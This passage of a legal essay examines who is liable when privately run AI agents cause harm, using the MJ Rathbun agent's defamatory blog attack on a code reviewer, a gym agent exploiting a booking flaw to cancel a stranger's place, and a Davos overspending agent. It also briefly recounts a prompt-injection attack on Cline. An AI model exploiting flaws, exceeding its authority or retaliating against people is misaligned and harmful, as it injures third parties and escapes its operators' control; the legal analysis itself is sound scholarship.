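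Tort law fits this case poorly because the user himself lost money and the organisers complained of a broken promise. A court hearing their claim would ask whether the agent had authority to make the deal. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) recommends using the law of agency, which governs people who act on another's behalf, to help decide who is liable when a shopping agent exceeds its actual or implied authority. Ayres and Balkin take a stricter view in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), arguing that people whose AI agents make contracts for them cannot object that they did not know what the agents were doing. Under that view, Heyneman might have owed the full 24,000 francs, while comparing the agent to a contractor would have put the loss on Shortwave.

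Roman law had a rule between these extremes. Slaves had no legal personality, but a master could give a slave a fund to trade with. Mukherjee and Chang explain that the master was fully liable for deals he had ordered, but his liability for other deals connected with managing the fund was capped at its value. Under a similar rule for software, Heyneman would have owed no more than the money he had put under the agent's control.

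### MJ Rathbun and the gym

Yao also divides the attack on Shambaugh into three stages. First, the operator set a lawful goal, to find bugs, submit fixes and blog about the work, and left the method to the agent, as one would with a contractor. The agent then responded to criticism of its code with a personal attack that the operator had not specifically asked for, which moves the case towards drift. Finally, it published the attack without human review. In Yao's view, the operator's responsibility depends on how much freedom they knowingly gave the agent and whether they disregarded signs of trouble. The developer or deployer may bear the main liability if the system let an agent publish such claims without permission or review.

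Whether the agent had taken up a new goal is harder to say than Yao suggests. It advertised the post to Shambaugh's colleagues and urged them to judge the code, which looks like pressure to get the change accepted. If so, the attack served the operator's goal. But in another post the agent recommended fighting back against discrimination, which looks more like a goal of its own. SOUL.md also contained an instruction to push back against anyone who bullied the agent. If the operator wrote that line, a court could trace the attack to the operator's instructions, but if the agent added it, the line is evidence that the agent had drifted from them.

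A full log might settle the point, but the operator is the person most likely to have it, because OpenClaw ran on a machine the operator controlled. Yao proposes that when logs are missing, courts draw conclusions against the developer or deployer who controlled the recording. Yao is thinking mainly of companies that might hide evidence, but the proposal would also count against a hobbyist who had deleted a self-hosted agent's logs.

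The gym incident is easier to classify. Bird wanted to move up the waitlist, and cancelling the first-place person's booking was a direct, if unfair, way to do it. The agent did not ask first, though the cancellation affected a third party and turned out to be irreversible. The contractor comparison therefore applies, and Bird is liable only if he controlled or approved the means, or was careless himself. Otherwise the person who lost the place would have to claim against Anthropic or OpenClaw's author.

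### Can the developer take the contractor's place?

The law spares people who hire contractors from liability partly because the victim can sue the contractor. In *Barclays*, for example, the claimants could have sued the doctor while he was alive. But an AI agent owns nothing, and no court would accept it as a defendant. If the law treated the agent as a contractor and spared its operator, the victim could sue neither of them.

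Some scholars would make agents legal persons. Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) quotes Shruti Rajagopalan's argument against this. Corporations, Hindu idols and rivers have had legal personality, but they have always acted through human officeholders whom a court could find, question and replace. An agent may have no such human behind it. A legal person with no money also could not pay damages.

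Yao puts the developer in the contractor's place. This works fairly well for the Davos case, because Shortwave sells a service, can build in spending limits, and can buy insurance and pass on the cost. But a roofer agrees to mend a particular roof and must pay for mending it carelessly, whereas Shortwave never agreed to get anyone into Davos. In Yao's own comparison, Shortwave is the firm that supplied the tools, and a firm that supplies a roofer's ladder does not pay for every accident on the roof. The victim of a careless roofer need only prove carelessness, but the victim of an agent would have to prove that complicated software was badly designed.

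Yao relies on strict liability for drift but does not consider free software, where it would be hard to establish. Mukherjee and Chang cite the American Law Institute's rules on product liability, which cover commercial sellers of tangible goods. OpenClaw is neither tangible nor for sale, and anyone can download its code and change it. A court could still ask whether OpenClaw's author was careless.

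Open-weight models, which their developers publish for anyone to download, also complicate Yao's proposal to hold developers liable for failing to limit what an agent can do. The developer of such a model does not know which tools an operator will connect to it and cannot add an approval step on somebody else's computer. The operator may also have retrained the model to refuse less. The developer remains responsible for the original training, but Yao's argument is mostly about permissions, and the operator of a self-hosted agent sets those.

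Yao's wording places liability on the developer or the *deployer* who put together the agent's abilities, which in the Davos case is most naturally Shortwave. A hobbyist who installs OpenClaw, chooses a model, adds skills, creates accounts and decides which actions need approval is both user and deployer. On this reading, the hobbyist resembles someone who hired a contractor and owes nothing as a user, but must pay as the deployer who supplied the dangerous tools. The contractor comparison therefore protects customers of commercial agents much more than people who build their own.

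According to Yao, a 2025 California law, AB 316, prevents a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from relying solely on the system's autonomy as a defence. MJ Rathbun's operator could not defeat a claim there merely by proving that the agent acted alone. The law does not specify how a court should divide the loss between the operator and the developers.

### Should operators answer as employers do?

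The contractor comparison also depends on a doubtful use of the control test. Yao asks whether the user actually controlled the agent's methods, but under the American test the right to control them is enough, so an employer who never checks on the staff is still an employer. An operator may read every message, forbid any command, rewrite SOUL.md and stop the agent halfway through a task. MJ Rathbun's operator used very little of this control but still had the right to it. Other factors also favour the employee comparison. The operator supplies the computer and the accounts, the arrangement lasts indefinitely, and the agent has no other customers. The agent also has no business of its own, which points towards employment under the English test.

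Lior (2020), in *AI Entities as AI Agents*, argues that the human behind an AI system should be liable as an employer is. Lior calls such systems "judgment-proof", meaning they have no money to pay damages. When a human worker is judgment-proof, the victim can still recover from the employer, and Lior wants the same result for software. Lior concedes that there is "something inherently false" about the comparison and values it mainly because it leads to strict liability, so the argument does not require agents to be much like employees.

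Lior favors strict liability mainly because it affects how much people use a technology as well as how carefully they use it. Suppose one hobbyist runs ten agents day and night and another runs one for an hour a week, both with reasonable care. The first creates far more risk, but neither is liable in negligence. If both had to pay for whatever harm their agents caused, the first would have reason to consider whether all ten were worth running.

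The human who must pay, whom Lior calls the principal, could be the owner, operator, user, designer, trainer or programmer. A court should decide case by case who was best able to monitor and direct the system, and several people may be liable together. In one of Lior's examples, a security robot ran over a small child at a shopping centre. If the centre owned the robot, chose its route and could monitor it, the centre would be the principal. The designer would also be liable if it knew of the fault and had not updated the software. Lior expects the principal to be the designer more often while a technology is new, and the operator more often once it is widely used. Self-hosted agents are an exception, because the operator has most of the control from the start.

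Lior and Yao disagree about whether software can go on a "frolic", the legal term for an employee pursuing his own ends instead of his employer's business. Lior thinks it cannot, because it has no private life or interests of its own. The danger is "excessive loyalty", in which a system takes extreme measures to complete its task. The gym agent fits that description well, and it resembles the London bus driver of 1862 who blocked a rival's bus to win passengers for his employer.

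MJ Rathbun is a harder case for Lior, who wrote when most AI systems did a single job. An agent that can rewrite its own standing instructions may acquire aims its operator never gave it. If a human programmer had published the attack, a court would ask whether he was trying to help the project or acting out of wounded pride, but that question may have no answer for an agent. This is a good reason to prefer Lior's simpler rule, which counts everything the agent does as work. The rule is harsh on an operator whose agent develops a wholly new aim, but the operator let the agent run and the victim had no say in that.

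### Can an agent commit a wrong?

Every version of the employee comparison also has a more technical problem. An employer is vicariously liable only if the employee has committed a wrong. O'Keefe (2025) points out in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* that an AI agent cannot commit a tort, because the law imposes no duties on it. In this respect it is like a cow, which also cannot break the law. Strictly speaking, then, MJ Rathbun committed no wrong for which its operator could be vicariously liable.

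Lior accepts that a principal whose AI causes harm is "primarily liable", and says that this makes no difference to the victim. It matters to the principal, who cannot recover the damages from the agent and may have insurance that covers only vicarious liability. It also matters to the victim, because a court needs a legal basis for making a careful operator pay, and vicarious liability cannot provide one if the agent did nothing wrong.

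O'Keefe, of the Institute for Law & AI, compares two solutions. Under the "fictive" approach, a court says that an agent broke the law if a human would have broken it by doing the same thing. This is easy to adopt and probably matches what people already mean when they say that an AI infringed copyright. O'Keefe prefers the "actual" approach, in which the law places real duties on agents. One reason is that agents may soon do things no human can, such as copying themselves or dealing with hundreds of people at once, and judges would struggle to imagine a human doing the same. Another is that a law written only for AI has no human equivalent. If agents had real duties, they could also commit torts, so the employer's rule could apply.

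In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose making AI agents "legal actors", with duties but no rights. They see no logical obstacle to this. The reverse is already common, as young children have rights without the usual duties. They write that we blame the stabber and not the knife, but that if a knife could tell that someone was about to use it for murder and could retract its blade, it would be reasonable to require it to. The only historical precedent they find for people with legal duties but no rights is slavery, which they firmly reject as a model.

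Many legal duties depend on what someone knew or intended. The article suggests a court could treat an agent as knowing whatever was in its input, and infer its intentions from its instructions and written reasoning. In MJ Rathbun's case, SOUL.md would then be evidence of both the agent's and the operator's state of mind.

This proposal mainly aims to make agents as capable as human experts, especially those in government, refuse illegal orders, rather than to compensate victims. A duty placed on an agent with no money gives Shambaugh nothing unless another rule makes the operator pay for the breach. A legislature could require operators to pay without first deciding what the agent owed anyone.

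Scholars disagree about whether liability of this kind would be enough. More than forty met in Cambridge in August 2025, and O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026) report in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* that some had confidence in rules adapted from employers' or corporate liability. Others doubted that liability would make people more careful once insurers were paying, since cyber insurance does not seem to have improved security much. The report adds that it may seem unjust to hold the human fully responsible when an agent uses criminal means to carry out an innocent request.

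Employers could make the same complaint. Morrisons had to compensate a customer beaten up by its petrol-station attendant, although nobody else at the company had wanted the attack. Vicarious liability determines who bears a loss, and having to pay does not imply that the employer is as guilty as the attacker. The complaint is stronger for a hobbyist, who has no revenue to offset the damages.

### Risky agents without intentions

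Ayres and Balkin avoid the problem of the agent's duties by assigning every duty to a human. They describe AI programs as risky agents without intentions, and worry that people could escape liability by using them wherever the law requires proof of intention. They therefore propose that courts either presume that a program intended the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions, or judge it by an objective standard such as reasonable care. The people who design, deploy or use the program would then answer for any failure to meet that standard.

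The law sometimes requires proof of what a defendant actually knew or intended, mainly to protect human freedom. Speakers might stay silent if they could lose everything over an honest mistake. Ayres and Balkin reply that a program has no freedom to protect and cannot be frightened into silence. Their argument is persuasive for the program itself, but less so for an operator who uses an agent to publish their own opinions and might well be frightened.

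Under their general principle, nobody should get "a reduced duty of care by substituting an AI agent for a human agent". In the gym case, a court would ask whether a human assistant would have acted reasonably by cancelling a stranger's booking to move Bird up the list, and the answer is plainly no. The same method works for the attack on Shambaugh. A human could certainly have written the post, even though no human could have kept up MJ Rathbun's 59 hours of activity. O'Keefe's worry about superhuman conduct therefore matters more for later cases than for these two.

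The principle does not settle whether an operator is more like an employer or someone who hires a contractor. Someone who replaces an employee with an agent would keep an employer's liability, and someone who replaces a freelancer would keep a hirer's protection, but most hobbyists aren't replacing anyone. MJ Rathbun's operator was running an experiment and, as far as anyone knows, would never have paid a programmer to do it. Ayres and Balkin also leave open whether the standard should be negligence or strict liability, so a court would still have to choose.

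Other writers reach similar conclusions without the employment comparison. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) separate an agent's legal status from who should answer for its acts, and list factors for treating its conduct as intentional without making it a legal person. In *Liability for AI Agents*, Herbosch (2025) thinks lawyers exaggerate how new the problem is. In Herbosch's view, agents largely resemble ordinary products, and tort law needs only specific adjustments. For example, courts could treat poor training data as a manufacturing defect, and handle uncertainty about what caused the harm as they do in medical cases where nobody can be sure that proper treatment would have cured the patient.

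Herbosch also distinguishes people who choose to rely on AI from those who have no choice, such as a patient who does not know that the hospital uses it. Heyneman chose his agent, so his claim is weaker than those of Shambaugh and the gym member, who did not choose the agents in their cases. But calling the agent a product mainly helps a victim sue its maker, who may be the wrong defendant if the agent is self-hosted.

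### Dangerous work and non-delegable duties

Even if a court treats the agent like a contractor, the operator could still be liable under the exceptions for dangerous work or non-delegable duties. Neither exception is limited to businesses. For example, a private householder who hires a contractor to blast a tree stump can be liable if the contractor does it carelessly.

The rule on dangerous work covers danger that comes from the job itself. Booking a pilates class and fixing a charting library are harmless jobs. The harm came from how the agent did them, much as bad driving and bad brakes, rather than the paving itself, injured Alice Mavrikidis. A victim could answer that the real activity was running an unsupervised agent with its own accounts on public websites, and that invented accusations and exploited flaws are risks peculiar to that activity. An American court might be open to this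 argument. An English court probably would not be, because the exception there covers only work that is exceptionally dangerous whatever precautions people take, and an approval step is an obvious precaution. The argument would be stronger against a hobbyist who told an agent to test strangers' servers for security flaws, since damage is a natural risk of that job.

Non-delegable duties based on a relationship would help even fewer victims. Under Lord Sumption's five features, the victim must already be in the defendant's care, and neither Shambaugh nor the gym member had any connection with the operator. A private individual could owe such a duty in other settings. For example, a childminder who lets an agent order the children's lunches might be liable if the agent ignored a note about a child's nut allergy.

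Both exceptions also require that the contractor was careless, which is again a problem because an agent has no duty of care to breach. Ayres and Balkin's objective standard could fill that gap. A legislature could require anyone who gives an agent an account on a public platform to ensure that it acts there with the care expected of a reasonable human, and could make that duty non-delegable. The operator would then be liable for breaching their own duty, and no court would have to decide whether the agent was an employee or a contractor. Bird would probably have to pay for the cancelled booking, if the law compensates that kind of loss at all. But an operator would owe nothing if their agent made a mistake that a sensible human assistant could also have made, whereas a rule modelled on the German one for pets could make them pay.

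## What care must a private individual take when running an agent?

In a negligence case, the court judges the operator's own conduct, so it doesn't have to decide whether an agent is more like a dog or a contractor. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) lists the user who gave an agent its task among those who may share responsibility, along with the model maker, the cloud provider and the company that deployed the agent. Most legal writing on the subject concerns the companies, but the same basic rules apply to someone running an agent at home.

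### Duty, breach and causation

People generally owe a duty of care to anyone their activities foreseeably put at risk. According to a Lawfare article on AI developers, this general duty covers harm to people and their property, while duties over reputation and emotional harm are more limited. Abungu (2026), in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, imagines an agent that controls a home's appliances and starts a fire by switching on the stove while the resident is asleep. If the fire spread next door, the operator would clearly have owed the neighbours a duty. Shambaugh and the gym member would each have to rely on one of the more limited duties.

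The next question is whether the operator took reasonable care. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand expressed this standard as a formula, in a dispute over a barge that broke loose in New York harbour while its attendant was ashore. Leaving out a precaution is careless when B < P × L, where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm it would prevent, and L is the loss if that harm occurs. The attendant had been away for 21 hours, and Hand thought it fair to expect someone aboard during working hours.

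Suppose an unsupervised agent writes posts about named people, and one post in every thousand does $20,000 of damage. The expected loss is then $20 a post, and reading a post takes a few minutes. On these invented figures, a reasonable operator would read each post but would not pay a lawyer to check it. Nobody knows the true rate, so a court would have to estimate it roughly.

The victim must also show that the missing precaution would probably have prevented the harm. MJ Rathbun published its attack eight hours into its 59-hour run, so an operator who checked on it once a day might well have found the post only after it was online. Requiring approval before the agent published anything would have given the operator a chance to stop the post. Shambaugh would have more trouble arguing that the operator was careless in choosing the model, because he does not know which model wrote the post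 and could hardly prove that another would have refused.

### Does the law expect less of an amateur?

The law makes little allowance for beginners. In *Vaughan v Menlove* (1837), a man built a haystack near his neighbour's cottages and ignored repeated warnings that it might catch fire, saying he would "chance it". The stack caught fire and the cottages burned too. Following his best judgement was no defence, because the test was what a person of ordinary prudence would have done. In *Nettleship v Weston* (1971), an English court held a learner driver to the standard of a competent driver after she hit a lamp post and injured the man teaching her.

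For some jobs, though, the standard is that of a competent amateur. In *Wells v Cooper* (1958), a householder fitted a door handle that came off in a visitor's hand, and the visitor fell. The court expected the householder to be reasonably competent at small carpentry jobs, not to have the skill of a professional working under contract, and he won. An agent that sorts its operator's own files is like the door handle. One with accounts on public platforms is more like the car, because strangers bear the risk and cannot tell a beginner's agent from an expert's. An operator who never learned what the agent's permissions meant would fail either standard.

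Pearson (2026) imagines an elderly blogger who posts a scandalous story that AI invented, perhaps without knowing that AI was involved. The blogger has much less reason to be suspicious than someone who installed OpenClaw and connected it to a model. American courts make allowances for children, except when they do something dangerous that adults normally do, such as driving. Courts can also take special knowledge into account, so they would expect more of the head of AI at a technology company, like Andrew Bird, than of a teenager.

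### Choosing and instructing an agent

A hirer must take care to choose a competent contractor, and an operator must take similar care in choosing a model and software. The nightclub in *Naylor* could rely on its doormen's licences, but no comparable scheme licenses language models, and most hobbyists cannot test a model thoroughly. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Agentic AI Part II* suggests that courts may ask whether companies took reasonable care in selecting an AI vendor. A private individual would probably do enough by picking an established model, reading the developer's warnings, keeping the software up to date and avoiding skills from unknown authors. Someone who deliberately picks a model that others have retrained never to refuse is more like the company that sent out a salesman with a record of violence.

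MJ Rathbun's operator spread the work over several providers so that none could see all of it. Changing models is not careless in itself, but spreading the work this way also made it less likely that a provider would notice something wrong.

An agent's instructions should cover the situations where it is likely to cause trouble. An agent that submits code to strangers will have some of it rejected, and MJ Rathbun's operator had also told the agent to blog frequently. A careful operator would have told it what to do after a rejection and forbidden it to write about individuals without permission. The instruction "Don't stand down" instead encourages an agent to contest a rejection. A written ban is still a weak precaution, since the model may not follow it and an OpenClaw agent can rewrite its own SOUL.md. The operator can at least prevent the rewriting by locking the file.

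### Permissions, limits and approval

The closest equivalent to the duty to restrain an animal is a duty to limit what an agent can do. Just as a farmer with a sound fence needn't watch the herd all night, an operator whose agent can draft posts but not publish them can safely leave it alone for much longer than one whose agent can publish.

Krebs on Security (2026) describes careful isolation as a basic part of securing agents, so that the operator controls who and what can communicate with them. One reason is *prompt injection*, in which planted text tricks an AI system into disregarding its safeguards. An attack on the coding assistant Cline began with prompt injection and installed a rogue copy of OpenClaw, with full access, on thousands of systems without consent. A court could hardly call those computers' owners careless for running an agent they did not know about. MJ Rathbun's operator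 did isolate the agent in a virtual machine, but this protected only the operator's own data, because the agent still had accounts through which it could reach strangers.

A spending cap would have stopped the Davos agent from promising 24,000 francs. Limits on the number of actions matter too. Axios reported that Dan Botero, an engineer, told an OpenClaw agent to get a government job, and it applied for 278 jobs on LinkedIn and Craigslist, as well as to two start-up accelerators and two hackathons. Botero could have corrected the misunderstanding early if he had capped the agent at ten applications a day.

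Yao's "Reasonable Agent" standard is a more systematic checklist of what developers should build into an agent. A hobbyist who assembles an agent from free parts can follow much of it too.

| Yao's requirement | What the developer should provide | What a hobbyist could do |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before high-risk acts | A description of the planned act and a request for confirmation | Require approval for payments, posts about people and changes to other people's accounts |
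| Openness about uncertainty | Sources and confidence estimates for important recommendations | Ask for a source for each factual claim about a person, and check it |
| Checks during long tasks | Regular tests of whether the agent is still pursuing the user's goal | Limit the length of each run and review the plan before the next one |
| Reliable logs | Records of instructions, actions and approvals that reveal any tampering | Keep copies where the agent cannot change them |

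Yao points out that coding tools such as Claude Code and Codex already ask for approval before some technical operations. They should also ask before an action that could have legal consequences, such as publishing a factual claim or affecting a third party. For an OpenClaw agent that runs for weeks, asking for permission once, during installation, achieves little. Yao argues that general permission to send replies does not cover inventing accusations, even when the user has knowingly switched to an autonomous mode.

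Yao admits that nobody has tested whether the standard works, and that users may get used to approval requests and click through them. An operator who has to approve every web search will soon stop reading the requests, so reserving approval for the few actions that could hurt someone else would be more reasonable. The operator also has to do some checking before approving, since Pearson's blogger could read the false story and still believe it.

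How often an operator should check an agent depends on what it can do between checks. Once a week may be enough for an agent that files receipts, but not for one that argues with strangers overnight. The operator should also know in advance how to stop the program, cancel its scheduled tasks and lock its accounts. After a report of harm, a reasonable operator would stop the agent before investigating.

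### Lending a car or a gun

Under the American doctrine of *negligent entrustment*, a person who carelessly gives something dangerous to someone unlikely to use it safely can be liable for the harm that results. For example, someone who lends a car to a person they know is drunk can be liable for the crash. The lender is liable for their own carelessness in lending the car, so the victim does not have to show that the driver was working for the lender.

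For an agent, the passwords and tools correspond to the car, and the model to the driver. An operator who gives a payment account to a model with a known habit of overspending makes much the same mistake as the lender. An agent cannot commit a wrong, but the operator can be liable because the wrong is the operator's own decision. The victim must still show that the operator knew, or had reason to know, that the agent was unfit for that particular power.

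Two English cases about boys with guns help show how far a prohibition protects a parent from liability. In *Donaldson v McNiven* (1952), a father let his 13-year-old son use an air rifle in the cellar and made him promise not to fire it outside. The boy broke his promise and injured a small child, but the father was not liable. In *Newton v Edgerley* (1959), a farmer let his 12-year-old son have a shotgun and told him not to take it off the farm or use it near other children. The boy took it out with friends, and one of them was shot. The farmer was liable because he should have foreseen the disobedience and taught his son how to handle the gun around other people.

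An operator who tells an agent not to harm anyone and then gives it every password is closer to the second father. Operators know from widely reported incidents that agents sometimes ignore instructions or find ways around them. They can also enforce a ban by withholding the password, which is easier than making a boy keep his promise.

### California's AB 316

Courts sometimes excuse a defendant because another person's free and deliberate act came between the defendant's carelessness and the harm. An operator might likewise argue that the agent chose the harmful act by itself. As Yao explains, California's AB 316, approved in October 2025, rules out autonomy as a standalone defence even for someone who only used the system, so it covers hobbyists as well as companies.

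The statute does not make operators strictly liable. A claimant must still prove every element of negligence, from the duty of care to the damage. If the stove in Abungu's example set fire to a neighbour's flat in Los Angeles, the operator could not win just by saying that the agent had turned it on, but could still argue that the appliance permissions were reasonable or that nobody could have foreseen a fire.

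AB 316 would probably not help the gym member, whose loss occurred in Melbourne. Whether it could help Shambaugh is unclear, partly because MJ Rathbun's operator has not revealed where they live.

### How much must an operator foresee?

An agent's exact actions are often hard to predict, so the operator's liability depends heavily on how specifically they must have foreseen the harm. Courts do not normally require foresight of every detail. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workmen left paraffin lamps around an open manhole. A boy knocked one into the hole, causing an explosion that burned him badly. He won because burns from a lamp were foreseeable, even though the explosion was not. The difficulty is deciding how broadly to describe the kind of harm, since a burn is much easier to foresee than an explosion of paraffin vapour.

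In *Holding AI Accountable* (2024), Lior treats foreseeability as a central obstacle to claims over AI. One answer, as Yao summarises it, is that alignment failures, in which a system does something its makers and users did not want, are foreseeable as a class even if each instance is a surprise. Abungu reports similar views from Gabriel Weil, who would hold a developer liable if the general risk was reasonably foreseeable, and Maarten Herbosch, who would ask whether a reasonable developer or user could have foreseen the category of harm.

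Abungu's argument is about developers and personal injury. Developers often choose accuracy and efficiency over predictability, so it would be unfair to let them use the resulting unpredictability as an excuse. Abungu would have courts recognise broad categories of foreseeable injury when deciding whether a duty exists, but examine the facts closely when deciding whether the duty was breached and how directly the breach led to the harm. The argument is weaker against a hobbyist, who did not design the model. But MJ Rathbun's operator chose "min supervision", and choosing not to watch an agent makes its conduct less predictable to the person running it.

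Yao accepts that general foreseeability can establish a duty but doubts that it can divide fault among several parties. General foreseeability is also too broad a test, because everyone knows that agents sometimes misbehave, and if that were enough, almost any harm would count as foreseeable. The better test is whether a reasonable operator would have foreseen this kind of harm from an agent with these powers. A reasonable operator who lets an agent publish blog posts without reading them first would foresee false statements about people, but not a power cut at a hospital.

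What counts as foreseeable also changes with experience. Legal experts in the Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* say that more frequent hacking by agents would make it easier to argue that such breaches were foreseeable. Monroy, in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*, warns companies that jurors may treat an AI's unexpected conduct as foreseeable evidence of inadequate safeguards. Jurors could view a private individual's agent the same way.

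### How careful were the two operators?

Shambaugh could best argue that the operator let an agent publish posts that nobody had read. The operator told it to blog frequently and not to ask about replies, although language models had been notorious for inventing facts since at least 2023, when lawyers filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had made up. The operator could reply that a campaign of revenge over rejected code was unprecedented, and that SOUL.md forbade the agent to be "an asshole". This reply would be strong if the court required the operator to have foreseen revenge, but weak if it was enough to foresee false claims about a real person.

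The operator's later conduct is harder to defend. Once the agent had reported the angry reaction, the operator could have read the post in minutes. The operator could presumably also have removed it and stopped the agent, but instead told the agent to be more professional and left it running for days. Because there was no second attack, Shambaugh could argue only that the post did further harm by staying online after a reasonable operator would have taken it down.

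Bird's first request was harmless, and a reasonable person might not have expected a gym's booking page to have a serious security flaw. But once the agent said it could book beyond the normal limit, someone with his expertise should have realised that it would exploit flaws, and told it to stop or to ask before acting. Instead he brought up the waitlist. If he only asked whether a move was possible, he may have expected an answer rather than an action, but telling the agent to wait for approval would have removed the ambiguity.

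He reacted much better than MJ Rathbun's operator did. He tried to restore the stranger's place, and according to 凤凰网's *澳大利亚出现首例自主网络攻击事件，AI智能体越权破解健身房系统* (2026), a Chinese account of the ABC's report, he then had the agent draft and send a security report to the software provider. The security report could have protected other members from the same flaw, but the person who had been first on the list needed something different, such as a call asking the gym's staff to restore the place by hand. Good conduct afterwards doesn't excuse earlier carelessness, though it can keep the damages from growing.

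### Is negligence enough?

Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* gives a qualified defence of negligence as the main rule for developers of general-purpose models, on the grounds that it is flexible enough for systems that do many different things and takes more account of benefits to outsiders than strict liability does. The second reason also has some force for hobbyists whose agents help other people, but almost none for those whose agents only do personal errands, such as booking pilates classes. An agent that fixes free scientific software may help thousands of people who pay its operator nothing, and strict liability would make the operator pay for the harm it causes without taking those benefits into account.

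The law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that courts that regard AI as socially useful are unlikely, under current law, to hold its developers strictly liable. Calo thinks negligence law can still encourage better testing and controls, as it has in computer security. For private operators, it also has the advantage of rewarding precautions they can manage, since someone who limits an agent's permissions and reads its posts before publication has a good defence.

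The main counterargument is that care may not be enough. Hawthorne wrote in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue* in October 2026 that if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk to third parties, AI companies and users of agents must consider whether negligence is an adequate framework. Suppose an operator approves a routine software update, and during the update the agent damages a stranger's server in a way no sensible check would have caught. Under negligence law, the operator owes nothing, and the stranger bears a loss from an activity that benefited someone else.

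Weil's forthcoming article *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, which Ramakrishnan cites, argues for strict liability and punitive damages (payments beyond the victim's loss, meant to punish) for advanced AI. In *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, Porcaro (2026) would place it in the existing American category of ultrahazardous activities, which also covers blasting. That category fits hobbyists badly. Under the Restatement, an activity qualifies only if it carries a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes care, and is not in common use. Booking classes carries no such risk, and hundreds of thousands of computers already run OpenClaw.

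A legislature could go further than the courts. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that a bipartisan group of US senators is pushing for civil and criminal liability for both makers and users of advanced models. But Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, warns that strict liability might not work and could limit open-source development, which hobbyists depend on.

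Neither incident shows that the negligence standard is too lenient, because both operators skipped easy precautions. A victim's more immediate problem is proof, since the operator holds the logs. Ramakrishnan proposes that when a model behaves much as a human criminal or deliberate wrongdoer would, the victim should be able to reach a jury without further evidence of carelessness. The proposal concerns developers, but a court could extend it to operators. Someone like the gym member could then get to trial by proving that the agent cancelled the booking, and the operator could still win by showing that they took care.

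## Do these rules cover defamation, hacking and financial loss?

An operator who was careless, or who counts as the keeper of a dangerous agent, may still owe nothing, because each rule compensates only certain kinds of loss. Animal law developed around bites, trampled crops and road accidents, while hobbyists' agents mostly harm reputations, accounts and money. The law has separate rules on defamation and hacking, but liability under them often depends on what a human knew or intended.

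### Which losses each rule covers

The American rules on animals apply only to physical harm, which the Restatement defines as injury to a person's body or damage to land or tangible property. Even if a court treated MJ Rathbun like a dog known to be vicious, Shambaugh would lose, because a blog post causes no physical harm. The Restatement's exceptions to the contractor rule, including the one for dangerous work, also cover only physical harm.

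The Animals Act is slightly broader. Under section 11, "damage" includes death, injury, disease and any impairment of a person's physical or mental condition, and "includes" leaves room for other losses, such as a dented car. If the attack had made Shambaugh mentally ill, his illness would at least have counted as damage. An English judge would be very unlikely to extend the word to a harmed reputation or a missed pilates class.

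German law covers more kinds of harm when a worker causes them than when an animal does. Section 833, on animals, covers only death, injury and damage to things. Section 831, on workers, covers any harm the worker unlawfully causes, which can include harm to reputation because German courts protect a general right of personality. A legislature that wanted to help people like Shambaugh could therefore adapt the rule on workers, though it might want to leave out the employer's defence of careful selection and supervision.

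The French rule on animals refers simply to "damage". French courts compensate financial loss and distress when the harm is certain and direct, and in 1962 France's highest civil court approved compensation for an owner's grief over a dead racehorse. A French-style rule for agents could therefore cover the gym member. It would probably not help Shambaugh, because French courts send most defamation claims to a press law of 1881, which gives victims only three months to sue.

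Under the common law, an employer is liable for any wrong an employee commits, so a newspaper must pay if its reporter libels someone. If the law treated agents like employees, the same rule would cover the Rathbun post, provided the law first accepted that software can defame someone.

| Rule | Injury or property damage | Reputation | Financial loss alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| American rules on animals | Yes | No | No |
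| Animals Act 1971 | Yes | Very unlikely | Very unlikely |
| German rule on animals | Yes | No | No |
| German rule on workers | Yes | Yes | Rarely |
| French rule on animals | Yes | Probably not | Yes, if certain and direct |
| Common-law rule on employees | Yes | Yes, if the employee defamed someone | Only if the employee's own wrong covers it |
| Common-law negligence | Yes | Rarely | Rarely |

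Deleted data is hard to place in this table. If an agent wipes a stranger's files, the disk still works, but the owner has lost something valuable. German courts have treated deletion as damage to the disk that held the data. American judges, mostly in insurance disputes, have disagreed about whether data is tangible property.

### Why negligence rarely covers money alone

Pure economic loss is financial loss that does not follow from injury to a person or damage to property. The usual English example is *Spartan Steel v Martin* (1973). Workmen carelessly cut the cable supplying a factory with electricity, and the metal in its furnace spoiled. The factory recovered £368 for the metal and £400 for the profit it would have made on it. It recovered nothing for the £1,767 it would have earned from four more batches while the power was off, because that loss did not result from damage to its property.

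Judges mainly fear that liability would have no limit. A single cut cable can stop thousands of businesses from trading for a day. The American judge Benjamin Cardozo warned in 1931 of liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". The main exception is for people who reasonably rely on professional advice, and the bar also does not protect someone who causes a loss by fraud. Neither exception covers a stranger who never dealt with the operator.

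The person who lost the gym place might do better in Australia than in England. In *Perre v Apand* (1999), a company supplied diseased seed potatoes to one farm, and Western Australia then refused potatoes from neighbouring farms, although their crops were healthy. The High Court let the neighbours recover damages for their lost sales. The company could have known who would suffer and roughly how many, and the neighbours could not protect themselves.

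Much of this applies to the gym waitlist. Moving someone up the list necessarily harms a small, known group of people who cannot prevent it, so there is little reason to fear unlimited liability. But the member lost only a chance of a place in one class, and may not have lost any money. The argument would matter more if an agent cancelled a stranger's flight or outbid other customers with money it had no authority to spend.

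### What would Shambaugh have to prove?

Defamation law exists to protect reputation, so the bar on pure economic loss does not apply to it. An American claimant must generally prove four things:

1. The defendant made a false statement of fact about the claimant that would damage the claimant's reputation.
2. The defendant published it, meaning communicated it to at least one other person.
3. The defendant was at fault, at least by being careless about whether it was true.
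4. The statement caused harm, or belongs to a class for which the law presumes harm.

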